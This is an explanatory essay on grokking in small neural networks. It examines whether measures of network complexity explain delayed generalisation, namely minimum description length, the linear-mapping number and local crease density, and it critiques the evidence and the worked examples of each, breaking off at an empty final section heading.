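# Grokking as compression: how the complexity of a network is measured, and whether its rise and fall explain delayed generalisation

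## Grokking and the idea of compression

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Usually, as the network improves on its training examples, it also improves on similar examples outside the training set. In grokking, the network fits its training examples almost perfectly but stays close to guessing on unseen examples for thousands of steps before becoming accurate on them. One family of explanations attributes this delay to compression, in which the network first stores a complicated solution and later replaces it with a simpler one. Testing this idea requires a way to measure how complicated a network is, and researchers disagree about which measure to use.

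The standard test case is addition modulo a prime number, such as 113. The network has to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112, subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The answers for all 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs form a square table. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of the cells and tests it on the rest. Each number enters the network as an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. In *Grokking*, the first report of the phenomenon, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the task to a Sudoku, because some cells are full and the network has to fill in the others.

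Their best-known result comes from division mod 97, with half the table in the training set. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to show how late generalisation can come, but they found the same pattern across many operations when the training set was close to the smallest that still led to generalisation. With more data the two accuracy curves rise together, and the delay grows quickly as data is removed. On one task (composing permutations of five objects), with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing 1% of the data added 40 to 50% to the median time to generalise. One operation, x³ + xy² + y mod 97, never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

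Describing what happens before or after grokking requires fixed points on these curves. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) defines the memorisation point as the first step with 99% training accuracy and the grokking onset as the first step with 95% test accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the table for addition mod 97. Every run memorised within 250 steps, and the runs that grokked reached the onset between steps 6,500 and 21,000. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), measures the delay as the ratio of the onset time to the memorisation time, which is at least 26 for the quickest of these runs and roughly 1,000 for the division example.

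The effect is strongest on small tables like these. *Omnigrok* (2022) also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly non-standard setup. Nearly all the evidence about compression therefore comes from toy arithmetic tasks.

### Two ways to fit the same pairs

A network with several hundred thousand weights can get every training pair right in more than one way. It can memorise the answers more or less pair by pair, so that the stored answer for (100, 50) doesn't help with (101, 50). Or it can compute the answers using a rule that all the pairs share.

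Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a transformer that had grokked addition mod 113 and worked out the shared rule it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the two inputs, a and b, by adding their angles. It then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. This score is largest when c is correct. With a single w, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five values of w, its key frequencies. The five waves peak together only at the right answer. Deleting the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

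The changeover was much more gradual than the jump in accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the circular mechanism grew between about step 1,400 and step 9,400, while the test loss (the error that training tries to reduce, here measured on unseen pairs) stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised parts faded. The network therefore held both the memorised and the circular solution for thousands of steps, so it is not obvious in advance when its complexity should start falling.

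Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With their settings the factor is 0.999 per step, so a weight that the training data don't reinforce loses almost two thirds of its size in 1,000 steps. Once the training loss is near zero, the data have little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them, which favours solutions that fit the data with smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any device that discourages large or intricate solutions). Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes to training. But grokking doesn't always require it. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, and Mehendale and Chopra trained a simpler network that grokked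 at about the same step with or without it.

### Counting in bits

Simplicity is usually measured in bits. Naming one of M equally likely outcomes takes log₂ M bits, so a coin toss takes one bit and an answer mod 113 takes 6.82. If a model assigns probability P to the outcome that occurs, an ideal code uses −log₂ P bits to send it, so a confident and correct model makes the message short. At 99% confidence in the right answer, the length falls from 6.82 bits to about 0.015. Entropy is the average of this length. Cross-entropy, the loss that most of these networks minimise, is the same average up to a change of units, so the training loss is already a message length.

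For a single object, such as a string of digits, the corresponding quantity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tossing a coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. There are far fewer short programs than possible sequences, so fewer than one coin-toss sequence in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

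Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, which is negligible for long objects but not for short ones. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and it can only be bounded from above. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original, so the original's complexity is at most their combined length. A better compressor might still lower this bound.

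Minimum description length (MDL), which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this into a usable rule for choosing between models. In its two-part form, it selects the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to describe the data once the hypothesis is known. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message. Alice and Bob both have the list of inputs, and Alice has to send Bob the answers. She may send a model first, if that makes the rest of the message short enough to pay for it.

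### What a lookup table costs

Suppose the inputs are 2,554 pairs for addition mod 113. This is 20% of all pairs, the same split that DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. If Alice sends no model, she sends the answer to each pair at 6.82 bits, about 17,400 bits in total.

If she sends Bob a lookup table as the model, he can read off every answer, so L(D | H) is zero. But the table consists of those same 2,554 answers and takes 17,400 bits to send, so the sum of the two terms is unchanged. DeMoss and colleagues make the general point that a model that only memorises is exactly as complex as the entropy it removes.

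The rule, written as `return (a + b) % 113`, takes only 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character, and Bob needs nothing else. An intermediate option is for Alice to use the fact that a + b = b + a and leave out the answer for (a, b) if the table already has the answer for (b, a). In a random 20% sample, this applies to about 250 pairs and saves some 1,700 bits, minus the small number needed to state the trick. It also gives Bob correct answers for the roughly 2,000 unseen pairs whose reversed versions were in training, about a fifth of the test set.

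| What Alice sends as a model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers, given the model | Total | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 17,400 | 17,400 | 1 in 113 |
| Lookup table | 17,400 | 0 | 17,400 | 1 in 113 |
| Lookup table without mirror images | about 15,700 | 0 | about 15,700 | about 20% |
| The rule | 160 | 0 | 160 | 100% |

The lookup table and the rule both bring the second term to zero, so they differ only in L(H). Neither training accuracy nor a near-zero training loss distinguishes them.

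A short description goes with accuracy on unseen pairs because few predictors have one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors have a description of k bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong on 5% of the full table has about a one in 2^189 chance of getting 2,554 randomly drawn pairs all right. At most 2^160 predictors are as short as the rule, so the chance that even one such inaccurate predictor among them gets all those pairs right is below one in 500 million. For a lookup table of 17,400 bits, the same calculation excludes only predictors that do worse than guessing, so a perfect fit to the training data gives no reason to expect accuracy on the remaining pairs.

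This argument requires Alice and Bob to fix their language before they see the data, and the figure of 160 bits depends on that language having a built-in remainder operator. Grünwald considers the choice of code for hypotheses the weak point of two-part MDL, since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. He also treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, a more modest position than believing that the world is simple. Yang and colleagues add that researchers still dispute whether this kind of reasoning applies to networks with far more weights than training examples.

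The transformer that Power and colleagues used had about 400,000 weights, not counting its input and output tables. At 32 bits each, they take up 12.8 million bits, over 700 times the size of the lookup table above. This total is the same before and after grokking, so if grokking is compression, the part of the weights' content that matters must shrink. The two main proposals for measuring that part are the linear-mapping number, which estimates how many different linear functions a network uses, and the compressed file size of the weights after irrelevant detail is removed.

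### Three claims in one slogan

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, argue that many explanations of grokking share one idea, which they sum up as "grokking is compression". A memorising solution is easier to learn and so comes first; a generalising solution is more efficient and so emerges later. The slogan can mean any of three things:

1. Complexity falls around the time of generalisation.
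2. The fall comes first and predicts generalisation.
3. The fall causes generalisation.

Papers in this field mix these claims. Nanda and colleagues looked for "hidden progress measures", which they define as metrics that come before a sudden change and are causally linked to it. This definition includes the second claim and something close to the third. DeMoss and colleagues observed that complexity fell as networks generalised, and suggested that the transition in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking.

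It is easiest to show that a fall in complexity coincides with generalisation. This requires tracking a complexity measure during training, both in networks that grok and in networks that memorise and never grok, because a fall that occurs in both has no special tie to generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra made this comparison for effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. In one of their transformer's matrices, effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in networks that did not. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports that complexity falls alongside generalisation, and presents its mechanism for transformers as a hypothesis.

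Showing that a measure predicts grokking requires runs with different onsets, a threshold chosen in advance, and a count of false alarms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, averaged over ten runs, a measure closely related to effective rank crosses a critical value before test accuracy rises. Mehendale and Chopra found that effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset. These results need not conflict, since a slow decline can cross a threshold long before it is at its steepest. The timing also depends on the measure. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, cites a measure of Fourier structure that settles some 1,700 steps before grokking, whereas the effective rank of the network's input table takes at least 10,000 steps after grokking to settle. One measure of periodicity that Mehendale and Chopra tracked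 rose before the onset, but it also rose in every network that never grokked, so its rise does not predict grokking.

Even if a measure of complexity predicted the onset of grokking perfectly, complexity might not cause grokking. Weight decay might simplify the weights and separately strengthen the generalising mechanism, so that the two change together without either causing the other. To test for causation, researchers have to change the complexity while holding everything else constant, and see whether the onset moves. Holding everything else constant is hard. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a weight matrix by writing it as a product of two smaller ones, but found that this rewriting shifts the onset by itself, so they had to compare against full-rank networks written the same way. In that comparison, low rank did not bring grokking forward, though this does not settle the matter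 for other kinds of complexity. DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on complexity during training, and their networks grokked. But they applied the penalty together with weight decay and random noise in the weights, and networks with weight decay alone also grokked.

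## The linear-mapping number

The linear-mapping number (LMN) starts from the fact that a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) computes a function made of linear pieces. A ReLU, the simplest common kind of neuron, adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as a change in the input doesn't switch any neuron on or off, the network's output changes in proportion to that change. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into linear regions, and within each region it computes one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Liu and colleagues compare this to origami, because the network folds a flat sheet of inputs along straight creases. Researchers had already used the number of regions as a measure of complexity, reasoning that more creases make a more complicated function.

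Counting regions only works for neurons whose activation function has a sharp corner. Many networks use smooth functions, such as the SiLU, which resembles the ReLU but bends gradually around zero. The slope of a SiLU network changes a little everywhere, so there are no separate regions to count. Liu and colleagues instead measure how close the output is to a straight line as one input is gradually changed into another, which is possible for any network.

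### The computation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Take two inputs, xᵢ and xⱼ, and move from one to the other in a straight line. The point at position t is xᵢ + t(xⱼ − xᵢ), where t takes 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.
2. Run the network at each of the 21 points, and fit a straight line to each of its outputs as a function of t. The quality of the fit is r², the share of the output's variation that the line accounts for. It is 1 for a perfectly straight output and 0 for one that rises and then falls symmetrically. The average of r² over all the outputs is the connectivity of the two inputs, Lᵢⱼ.
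3. Do this for every pair among N inputs and write the results into an N × N matrix L, with ones on the diagonal.
4. Find the eigenvalues of L, take their absolute values, and divide each by their total. This gives N numbers p₁, …, p_N that add up to 1, like a set of probabilities.
5. Compute their entropy in bits, S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and set LMN = 2^S.

Steps 4 and 5 estimate how many groups the inputs form, where two inputs count as sharing a linear map if the output between them is straight. Suppose six inputs form three pairs, with perfect connectivity inside each pair and none between pairs. With the inputs in a suitable order, L consists of three 2 × 2 blocks of ones and is zero elsewhere. An m × m block of ones has one eigenvalue equal to m, because multiplying it by a column of ones gives m in every row, and its other eigenvalues are zero. So L has three eigenvalues of 2 and three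 of 0. Dividing them by their total, 6, turns each 2 into ⅓, so the entropy is log₂ 3 and the LMN is 3. In general, c equal groups among N inputs give c non-zero eigenvalues of N/c, which become 1/c after division by their total, so S = log₂ c and LMN = c. A network that computes a single affine function has perfect connectivity between all its inputs, so its LMN is 1.

Liu and colleagues estimated the number of clusters in L with von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to measure the uncertainty in a quantum state. A clustering algorithm would have given a count that jumps between whole numbers and may depend on the algorithm's settings. Friedman and Dieng (2022) had published essentially the same formula a year earlier in *The Vendi Score*, as a measure of how diverse a dataset is. They based it on ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of species in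 a population. They also pointed out that their score equals the effective rank of the similarity matrix. The same is true of the LMN, because the absolute eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are its singular values. The LMN is therefore the effective rank that Mehendale and Chopra tracked, computed on a matrix of connectivities instead of a matrix of weights.

Friedman and Dieng define the Vendi Score for similarity matrices with no negative eigenvalues, but the LMN's connectivity matrix L can have them. Take the function f = uv and the three points A = (1, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (2, 1). Only v changes from A to B, and only u changes from B to C, so the output changes linearly along both paths. From A to C the output rises from 2 to 2.25 and returns to 2, which gives r² = 0. A and B therefore appear to share a linear map, as do B and C, but A and C don't. The eigenvalues of L are 2.41, 1 and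 −0.41, and the LMN is about 2.4, which doesn't correspond to any grouping of three points. Liu and colleagues found only a few small negative eigenvalues in their networks, so taking absolute values probably changed little.

### Worked examples with two inputs

For two inputs and a single output, L is a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and r² off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 + r² and 1 − r², and dividing them by 2 gives p₁ and p₂.

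Suppose the output rises steadily to the midpoint of the path and then falls back at the same rate. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so r² = 0. Both eigenvalues are then 1, the entropy is one bit, and the LMN is 2. This matches the number of linear regions on the path, one on each side of the midpoint.

Now suppose the output comes from one ReLU neuron that is off for the first half of the path and on for the second, so that it stays at zero and then rises. This path also crosses two linear regions. But a straight line fits the output quite well, with r² = 0.8. The eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, which become 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits, and the LMN is 2^0.47, or about 1.38. Moving the kink along the path changes the LMN again:

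| Output on the way from one input to the other | r² | p₁ and p₂ | LMN | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat for the first 10%, then rising | 0.995 | 0.998 and 0.002 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Flat for the first half, then rising | 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Flat for the first 90%, then rising | 0.24 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 1.94 | 2 |
| Symmetric tent | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

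The LMN therefore seems best read as a graded measure of how much the network's function bends between the chosen inputs, on a scale where c equal clusters, with perfect connectivity inside them and none between them, score c. It does not count linear regions, even for ReLU networks. With two inputs, it can take any value from 1 to 2 when there are exactly two regions, and it can't exceed 2 even when there are a hundred. In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) write that in simple examples the LMN corresponds exactly to the number of distinct linear regions. That is right for clusters of the kind just described, but wrong for a single neuron with a kink in the middle. In the slides for a talk, *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch more carefully describes the LMN as counting "effective" linear regions in simple settings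 and tracking nonlinear complexity more generally.

Using r² also means that a tiny wobble in one output lowers the connectivity as much as a large swing of the same shape, because r² does not depend on the size of the changes. A network for addition mod 31 has 31 outputs, one score for each possible answer, and all 31 count equally in the average, even the scores of answers that are never close to being chosen. In addition, r² is undefined for an output that stays exactly constant, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This hardly matters for smooth neurons, but an output that depends on a single ReLU neuron is constant wherever that neuron is off.

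### Dependence on the inputs

Unlike a region count, the LMN depends on the chosen inputs as well as the network. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute |x|, which has two linear regions, one on each side of zero. With inputs −1 and 1, the output traces a symmetric V and the LMN is 2. With inputs −1 and 3, the kink is off-centre and the LMN drops to about 1.4. With inputs 1 and 3, the LMN is 1 because the path between them never reaches the kink. This dependence on inputs is partly an advantage, because kinks where there are no data don't affect the network's answers. But two LMNs are comparable only if they come from the same inputs, or at least from samples drawn the same way.

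The LMN also cannot exceed the number of inputs. Friedman and Dieng show that their score lies between 1, when all the items are identical, and n, when all n are completely dissimilar. An LMN of 15 is therefore far below the maximum for 1,000 inputs, but for 20 inputs it would mean that hardly any two share a map.

The LMN also depends on the sizes of the groups. Friedman and Dieng prove a rule for samples made up of unrelated groups, and it gives two clusters containing 90% and 10% of the inputs a score of 2^0.47, or 1.38. This is the same value as for the kink at the midpoint, even though the clusters have two separate linear maps and each input belongs to exactly one. A network could keep a special linear map for a handful of difficult inputs, and this would barely raise the LMN.

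The LMN takes a lot of computation. All 961 inputs for addition mod 31 form 461,280 pairs, and at 21 points per pair, measuring the LMN once during training takes nearly ten million runs of the network. The time to find the eigenvalues also grows with the cube of the number of inputs. For larger tasks, an experimenter would have to use a small sample of inputs and accept the lower ceiling this puts on the LMN.

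### The three tasks

Liu and colleagues measured the LMN during training on three tasks: addition mod 31, composition in S4, and 5-digit XOR. S4 is the group of all 24 ways to reorder four objects, and the network has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as two in succession. XOR compares two five-digit binary numbers and writes 1 wherever their digits differ, so 01100 and 01010 give 00110. The full tables have 961, 576 and 1,024 entries, respectively. Each network trained on a random 80% of its table and was tested on the rest.

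The networks were small, with three fully connected layers and 100 SiLU neurons in each hidden layer. Each input symbol entered the network as an embedding, a list of 32 numbers adjusted during training. Liu and colleagues trained the networks for 20,000 steps with AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating the weights. They used the cross-entropy loss, a learning rate of 0.001, and a weight decay of 0.2.

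For each pair of inputs, they took the two patterns of activity in the first hidden layer, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and followed the effect on the final outputs. Because they didn't interpolate between the inputs themselves, the LMN in their main results describes only the part of the network after the first hidden layer.

On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. For addition and S4, it then began to level off. As it fell, it was roughly linearly related to the test loss. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, also changed during this period, but its relation to the test loss was curved and more complicated. Liu and colleagues prefer the LMN partly for this reason and partly because the L2 norm can change when the network's function doesn't. In a purely linear network, doubling the weights of one layer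 and halving those of the next changes the norm but leaves every output the same. The LMN of a linear network is always 1. The LMN can also be interpreted in terms of information, as the number of linear maps needed to describe what the network does.

These curves support the claim that complexity falls around the time of generalisation, but they give much less support to the claim that it falls first. Liu and colleagues date generalisation to the step at which test accuracy reaches 100%, so the period in which the LMN falls includes the whole rise in test accuracy. If the LMN is a linear function of the test loss at the same step, it gives no earlier warning than the test loss does. If the same relation held in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the LMN would have stayed as flat as the test loss while the circular mechanism grew. The LMN does have the practical advantage of requiring only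 inputs, not correct answers.

Liu and colleagues base their comparison with the L2 norm on plotted curves for the three tasks, and they report no repeat runs from different random starting weights. Any two quantities that decline steadily over the same few thousand steps will be closely correlated, so a straighter line for one of them in a single run is modest evidence.

### A rise before the fall

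For addition mod 31, Liu and colleagues also show the connectivity matrix. Connectivity between inputs is high before training (step 0), much weaker just after memorisation (step 200), and stronger again just after generalisation (step 7,600). The LMN therefore rises while the network memorises and falls afterwards.

Connectivity is high at the start because a new network has small random weights, so its neurons receive inputs close to zero, where the SiLU is almost a straight line. The whole network is then close to a linear function, which is simple but can't solve the task. In terms of description length, L(H) is small and L(D | H) is as large as it can sensibly be. A low LMN therefore indicates a good solution only in a network that already fits its training data.

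The same property of the SiLU could also explain the later fall in the LMN. As weight decay shrinks the weights after memorisation, the neurons receive smaller inputs, which moves them back towards the nearly straight part of the curve. The LMN could then drop even if the network went on using the memorised solution. Measuring the LMN of networks that memorised and never generalised under the same weight decay would help to rule this out, but Liu and colleagues don't report it. Repeating the experiment with ReLU neurons would also help. In a ReLU network without added constants, shrinking all the weights by the same factor only rescales the outputs, so the LMN would not change.

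The effect also depends on the layer. In an appendix on addition mod 31, Liu and colleagues compare the LMN measured from the embeddings, from the first hidden layer and from the second. Only the first hidden layer shows a decline between memorisation and generalisation, and the other two curves flatten out soon after memorisation. They explain that the network has not yet processed the embeddings, so straight lines between them have no meaningful relation to the outputs, while the second hidden layer is so close to the outputs that its LMN follows the training curve. This explanation is plausible for a network with two hidden layers, but it doesn't help researchers choose a layer in a network with twenty. Choosing the layer with the clearest decline after seeing all the curves would make a decline easy to find.

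### The second rise in XOR

The XOR network behaved differently after it generalised. Its LMN fell to 15, rose to 20, and then fell again. Liu and colleagues compare this pattern to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the two numbers, 15 and 20, are counts of the cases the network treats separately. For each of the five positions, the network receives one digit from each input, so there are four possible cases: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A network could treat all four separately, which makes 20 cases across the five positions, or it could use the symmetry of XOR to treat (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case, which makes 15. On this reading, the network has two solutions that generalise almost equally well. It moves from the three-case solution to the four-case one, perhaps because it doesn't yet handle the symmetry perfectly and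 does better for a while by treating the mirror-image cases separately, and later it returns to the three-case solution. The only evidence Liu and colleagues offer is that these counts match the two numbers, and they left the mechanism to later work.

The definition of the LMN makes this reading hard to accept. Every input contains all five digits, so if each combination of cases had its own linear map, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 maps with four cases per digit, and 3⁵ = 243 with three. The LMN follows the same rule, because the entropies of independent choices add and their exponentials multiply. To get 20 by addition, the inputs would have to split into 20 equal groups, each belonging to one case of one digit, which is impossible because every input contains all five digits.

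Inputs could instead be partly connected when they agree on some digits. If the connectivity of two inputs is the fraction of the five digits on which they fall into the same case, the LMN over all 1,024 inputs is 13.4 for four cases and 7.9 for three. The number 15 also has a smaller problem. When (0,1) and (1,0) merge, the three cases contain a quarter, a quarter and a half of the inputs, and clusters of those sizes count as 2^1.5, or about 2.8, instead of 3. Some other pattern of partial connections might still produce 15 and 20, but nobody has shown which.

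Symmetry alone doesn't distinguish XOR from addition either. Addition mod 31 also gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), so a network could treat the two orders separately there too, but the LMN for addition levelled off without a second rise.

The closest evidence on how networks solve XOR comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. They trained two-layer networks on XOR of six-digit binary numbers. Before training, they used the statistics of the data to predict that the weights would form a set of 64 parity patterns, known as the Hadamard basis. Each pattern picks out some of the six digits and has the value +1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. Multiplying a pattern's values for two inputs, a and b, gives its value for a XOR b, so these patterns play the same role for XOR as waves around a circle do for modular addition.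 During training, some neurons' weights concentrated on a single pattern, the same one for both inputs and the output. The neurons with the largest weights tended to be the most concentrated.

This fits one half of the explanation by Liu and colleagues. A neuron that adds a pattern's values for the two inputs with equal weight receives 2, 0 or −2, so it deals with three cases, because (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both give 0. If the two weights differ slightly, it deals with four. The other half, the factor of five, fits less well. For five-digit numbers there are 31 patterns that aren't constant, and only five of them depend on a single digit. If the network uses parities of several digits together, there is no reason to count digits. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure the LMN, and their networks have a different architecture, so the XOR network of Liu and colleagues may still have worked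 digit by digit. One could test this by forcing the network to treat its two inputs identically, for example by adding their embeddings together before the first layer. Such a network gives the same output for (0,1) and (1,0), so if the explanation is right, the rise to 20 should disappear.

### Later uses

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark presented the same work as *Grokking as Simplification*, a spotlight at a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Later papers have tended to cite the result without measuring the LMN again. Mehendale and Chopra, for instance, list it as evidence that complexity falls around the jump in accuracy, but their own experiments examine the rank of weight matrices. In their fully connected network, the effective rank of the first layer's weights stayed near its maximum until after grokking began, then fell, whereas Liu and colleagues saw the LMN falling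 before test accuracy had finished rising.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh use the LMN in support of a broader proposal, that networks learn in a fast phase of curve fitting followed by a slow phase of compression. They describe how the LMN and related counts of regions near the data keep falling after the training loss has levelled off. But they take this from earlier work. Their own experiments follow the mutual information between a network's inputs and its hidden neurons, which is the number of bits that the activity of the neurons reveals about the input. They trained transformers on division mod 96 and on composition of permutations of five objects. On division, this information began to decrease at about the time the network finished fitting its training data, near step 5,000, and settled at around step 100,000, when test accuracy reached its maximum. The result is compatible with a falling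 LMN, though it doesn't replicate one, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh themselves call the two-phase picture a plausible interpretation that needs more work.

Liu and colleagues only observed the LMN during ordinary training, so none of this shows whether a falling LMN causes generalisation. The obvious experiment is to add the LMN to the training loss as a penalty and see whether the network generalises sooner. De Mello Koch lists this among future directions, along with penalties on mutual information and on the number of regions. The penalty would need careful tuning, because too strong a penalty would stop the network from fitting the data at all. The lowest possible LMN belongs to a linear function, and Wang and colleagues found that on modular addition a two-layer network with linear neurons could hardly learn even its training set. A penalty that begins only after memorisation would be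 a fairer test, as long as the experimenter also checks that it doesn't simply shrink the weights.

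## Counting linear regions near the data

The LMN depends on how straight a network's output stays between pairs of data points. Another approach is to estimate how densely the linear regions are packed around each data point.

Each crease between regions consists of the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron switches where its sum w·x + b is zero, so its crease is a line if the input has two dimensions and a hyperplane if it has more. A second-layer neuron's crease is flat in the space of first-layer outputs, but in the input space it bends wherever it meets a first-layer crease. Crossing a single crease switches one neuron, so the affine functions on the two sides differ only by that neuron's contribution.

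Counting all the regions of a network with hundreds of inputs is intractable. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) instead estimates local complexity, the density of region boundaries in a small neighbourhood of a data point.

### The estimator

1. Take a data point x and choose 25 random directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other.
2. Move a distance r = 0.005 forwards and backwards along each direction. This gives 50 points, the corners of a small diamond-shaped body around x.
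3. Feed the corners into the first layer and count the neurons whose sum w·x + b is positive at some corners and negative at others. The crease of each such neuron cuts through the body.
4. Pass the corners through the layer and repeat the count in the next one, using their new positions.
5. Add up the counts for all the layers, and average over about 1,000 data points.

The corners are enough because a sum like w·x + b takes its largest and smallest values on the body at corners. Suppose a neuron's sum is 0.002 at x and changes by 1 per unit of distance in one of the directions. At the two corners along that direction, each 0.005 from x, the sum is 0.007 and −0.003. The signs differ, so the neuron is counted. In later layers the method is only approximate, because the earlier layers have bent the body and the corners no longer outline it exactly. In a convolutional network (a standard design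 for images), Humayun and colleagues found that this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large r, but stayed low for r up to 0.014.

The method counts creases, and the number of regions they form depends on how they cross. Humayun and colleagues checked the count against SplineCam, a program that computes regions exactly, at 20 points during the training of a small network, and the two curves had a similar shape. The estimate took about 28 seconds for 1,000 images and an 18-layer network on one graphics card, and it doesn't require labels for the images.

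But the neighbourhood is very small. Many of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 25 random directions capture little of a typical neuron's 784 weights, so a first-layer crease is counted only if it passes within roughly 0.0004 of an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, images of different digits are usually several units apart, so local complexity contains almost no information about the space between them.

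### Three phases

Humayun and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Local complexity around the data fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training images, and began to fall again at about step 10,000. They saw the rise and the second fall in many other settings, including convolutional networks on small colour photographs, a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare, and a transformer trained on modular addition. The first fall depends on the starting weights and disappeared when those weights were much larger than usual.

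During the second fall, the density of creases also dropped around random points in the input space. To see where the creases were going, Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw every crease on a flat slice through three training images. Late in training, the creases were concentrated around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another, a shift they call region migration. In one MNIST network at step 95,381, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Creases probably end up there because a classifier's output has to change sharply at the decision boundary and can be almost flat elsewhere. Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the move happens so late.

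They use the word "grokking" more broadly than usual. Most of their evidence concerns what they call delayed robustness, a late rise in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are test images altered slightly to mislead the network. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy by step 200,000. Ordinary test accuracy had levelled off before the second fall in local complexity began, so a network can generalise to unseen images while the density of creases around its data is still high.

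Humayun and colleagues observed grokking in the usual sense in two of their settings, the modular-addition transformer and an MNIST network whose starting weights they had multiplied by eight. In the transformer, the linear regions migrated during grokking. They report that the second fall in the region count always comes before the delayed improvement, but they judge this from plotted curves and don't set a threshold for either event.

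### Depth, data and random labels

Humayun and colleagues also varied the training setup and recorded whether delayed robustness arrived earlier or later.

| Change | Task | Delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MNIST | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Shakespeare | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | MNIST | Earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images | MNIST | Earlier |
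| The same increase, with random labels | MNIST | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST | Later |
| Adding batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Absent or much later |

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's inputs using the average and spread of the current batch of examples. This keeps the creases close to the training data, which would explain why batch normalisation interferes with their migration.

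The random-label experiment is the most informative for the compression hypothesis. Random labels follow no rule, so the network can only memorise them. Using more randomly labelled images made the rising phase longer, but the regions still migrated afterwards. Migration therefore can't be a sign that the network has found a general rule. Networks seem to do this after fitting their training data, whether or not the data contain a pattern.

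The fall also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, r. In the shallowest MNIST network, it appeared with a larger r but not a smaller one, which suggests that some boundaries between linear regions stayed very close to the training images.

The results on weight decay are hard to reconcile. In the table, weight decay delays robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues write that it hastens migration at some strengths and delays it at others, and elsewhere that more weight decay delays or removes the second fall. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that stronger regularisation reliably makes grokking happen earlier. Migration doesn't require weight decay, since most of the networks outside the MNIST experiments had none.

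### A bound from weight decay

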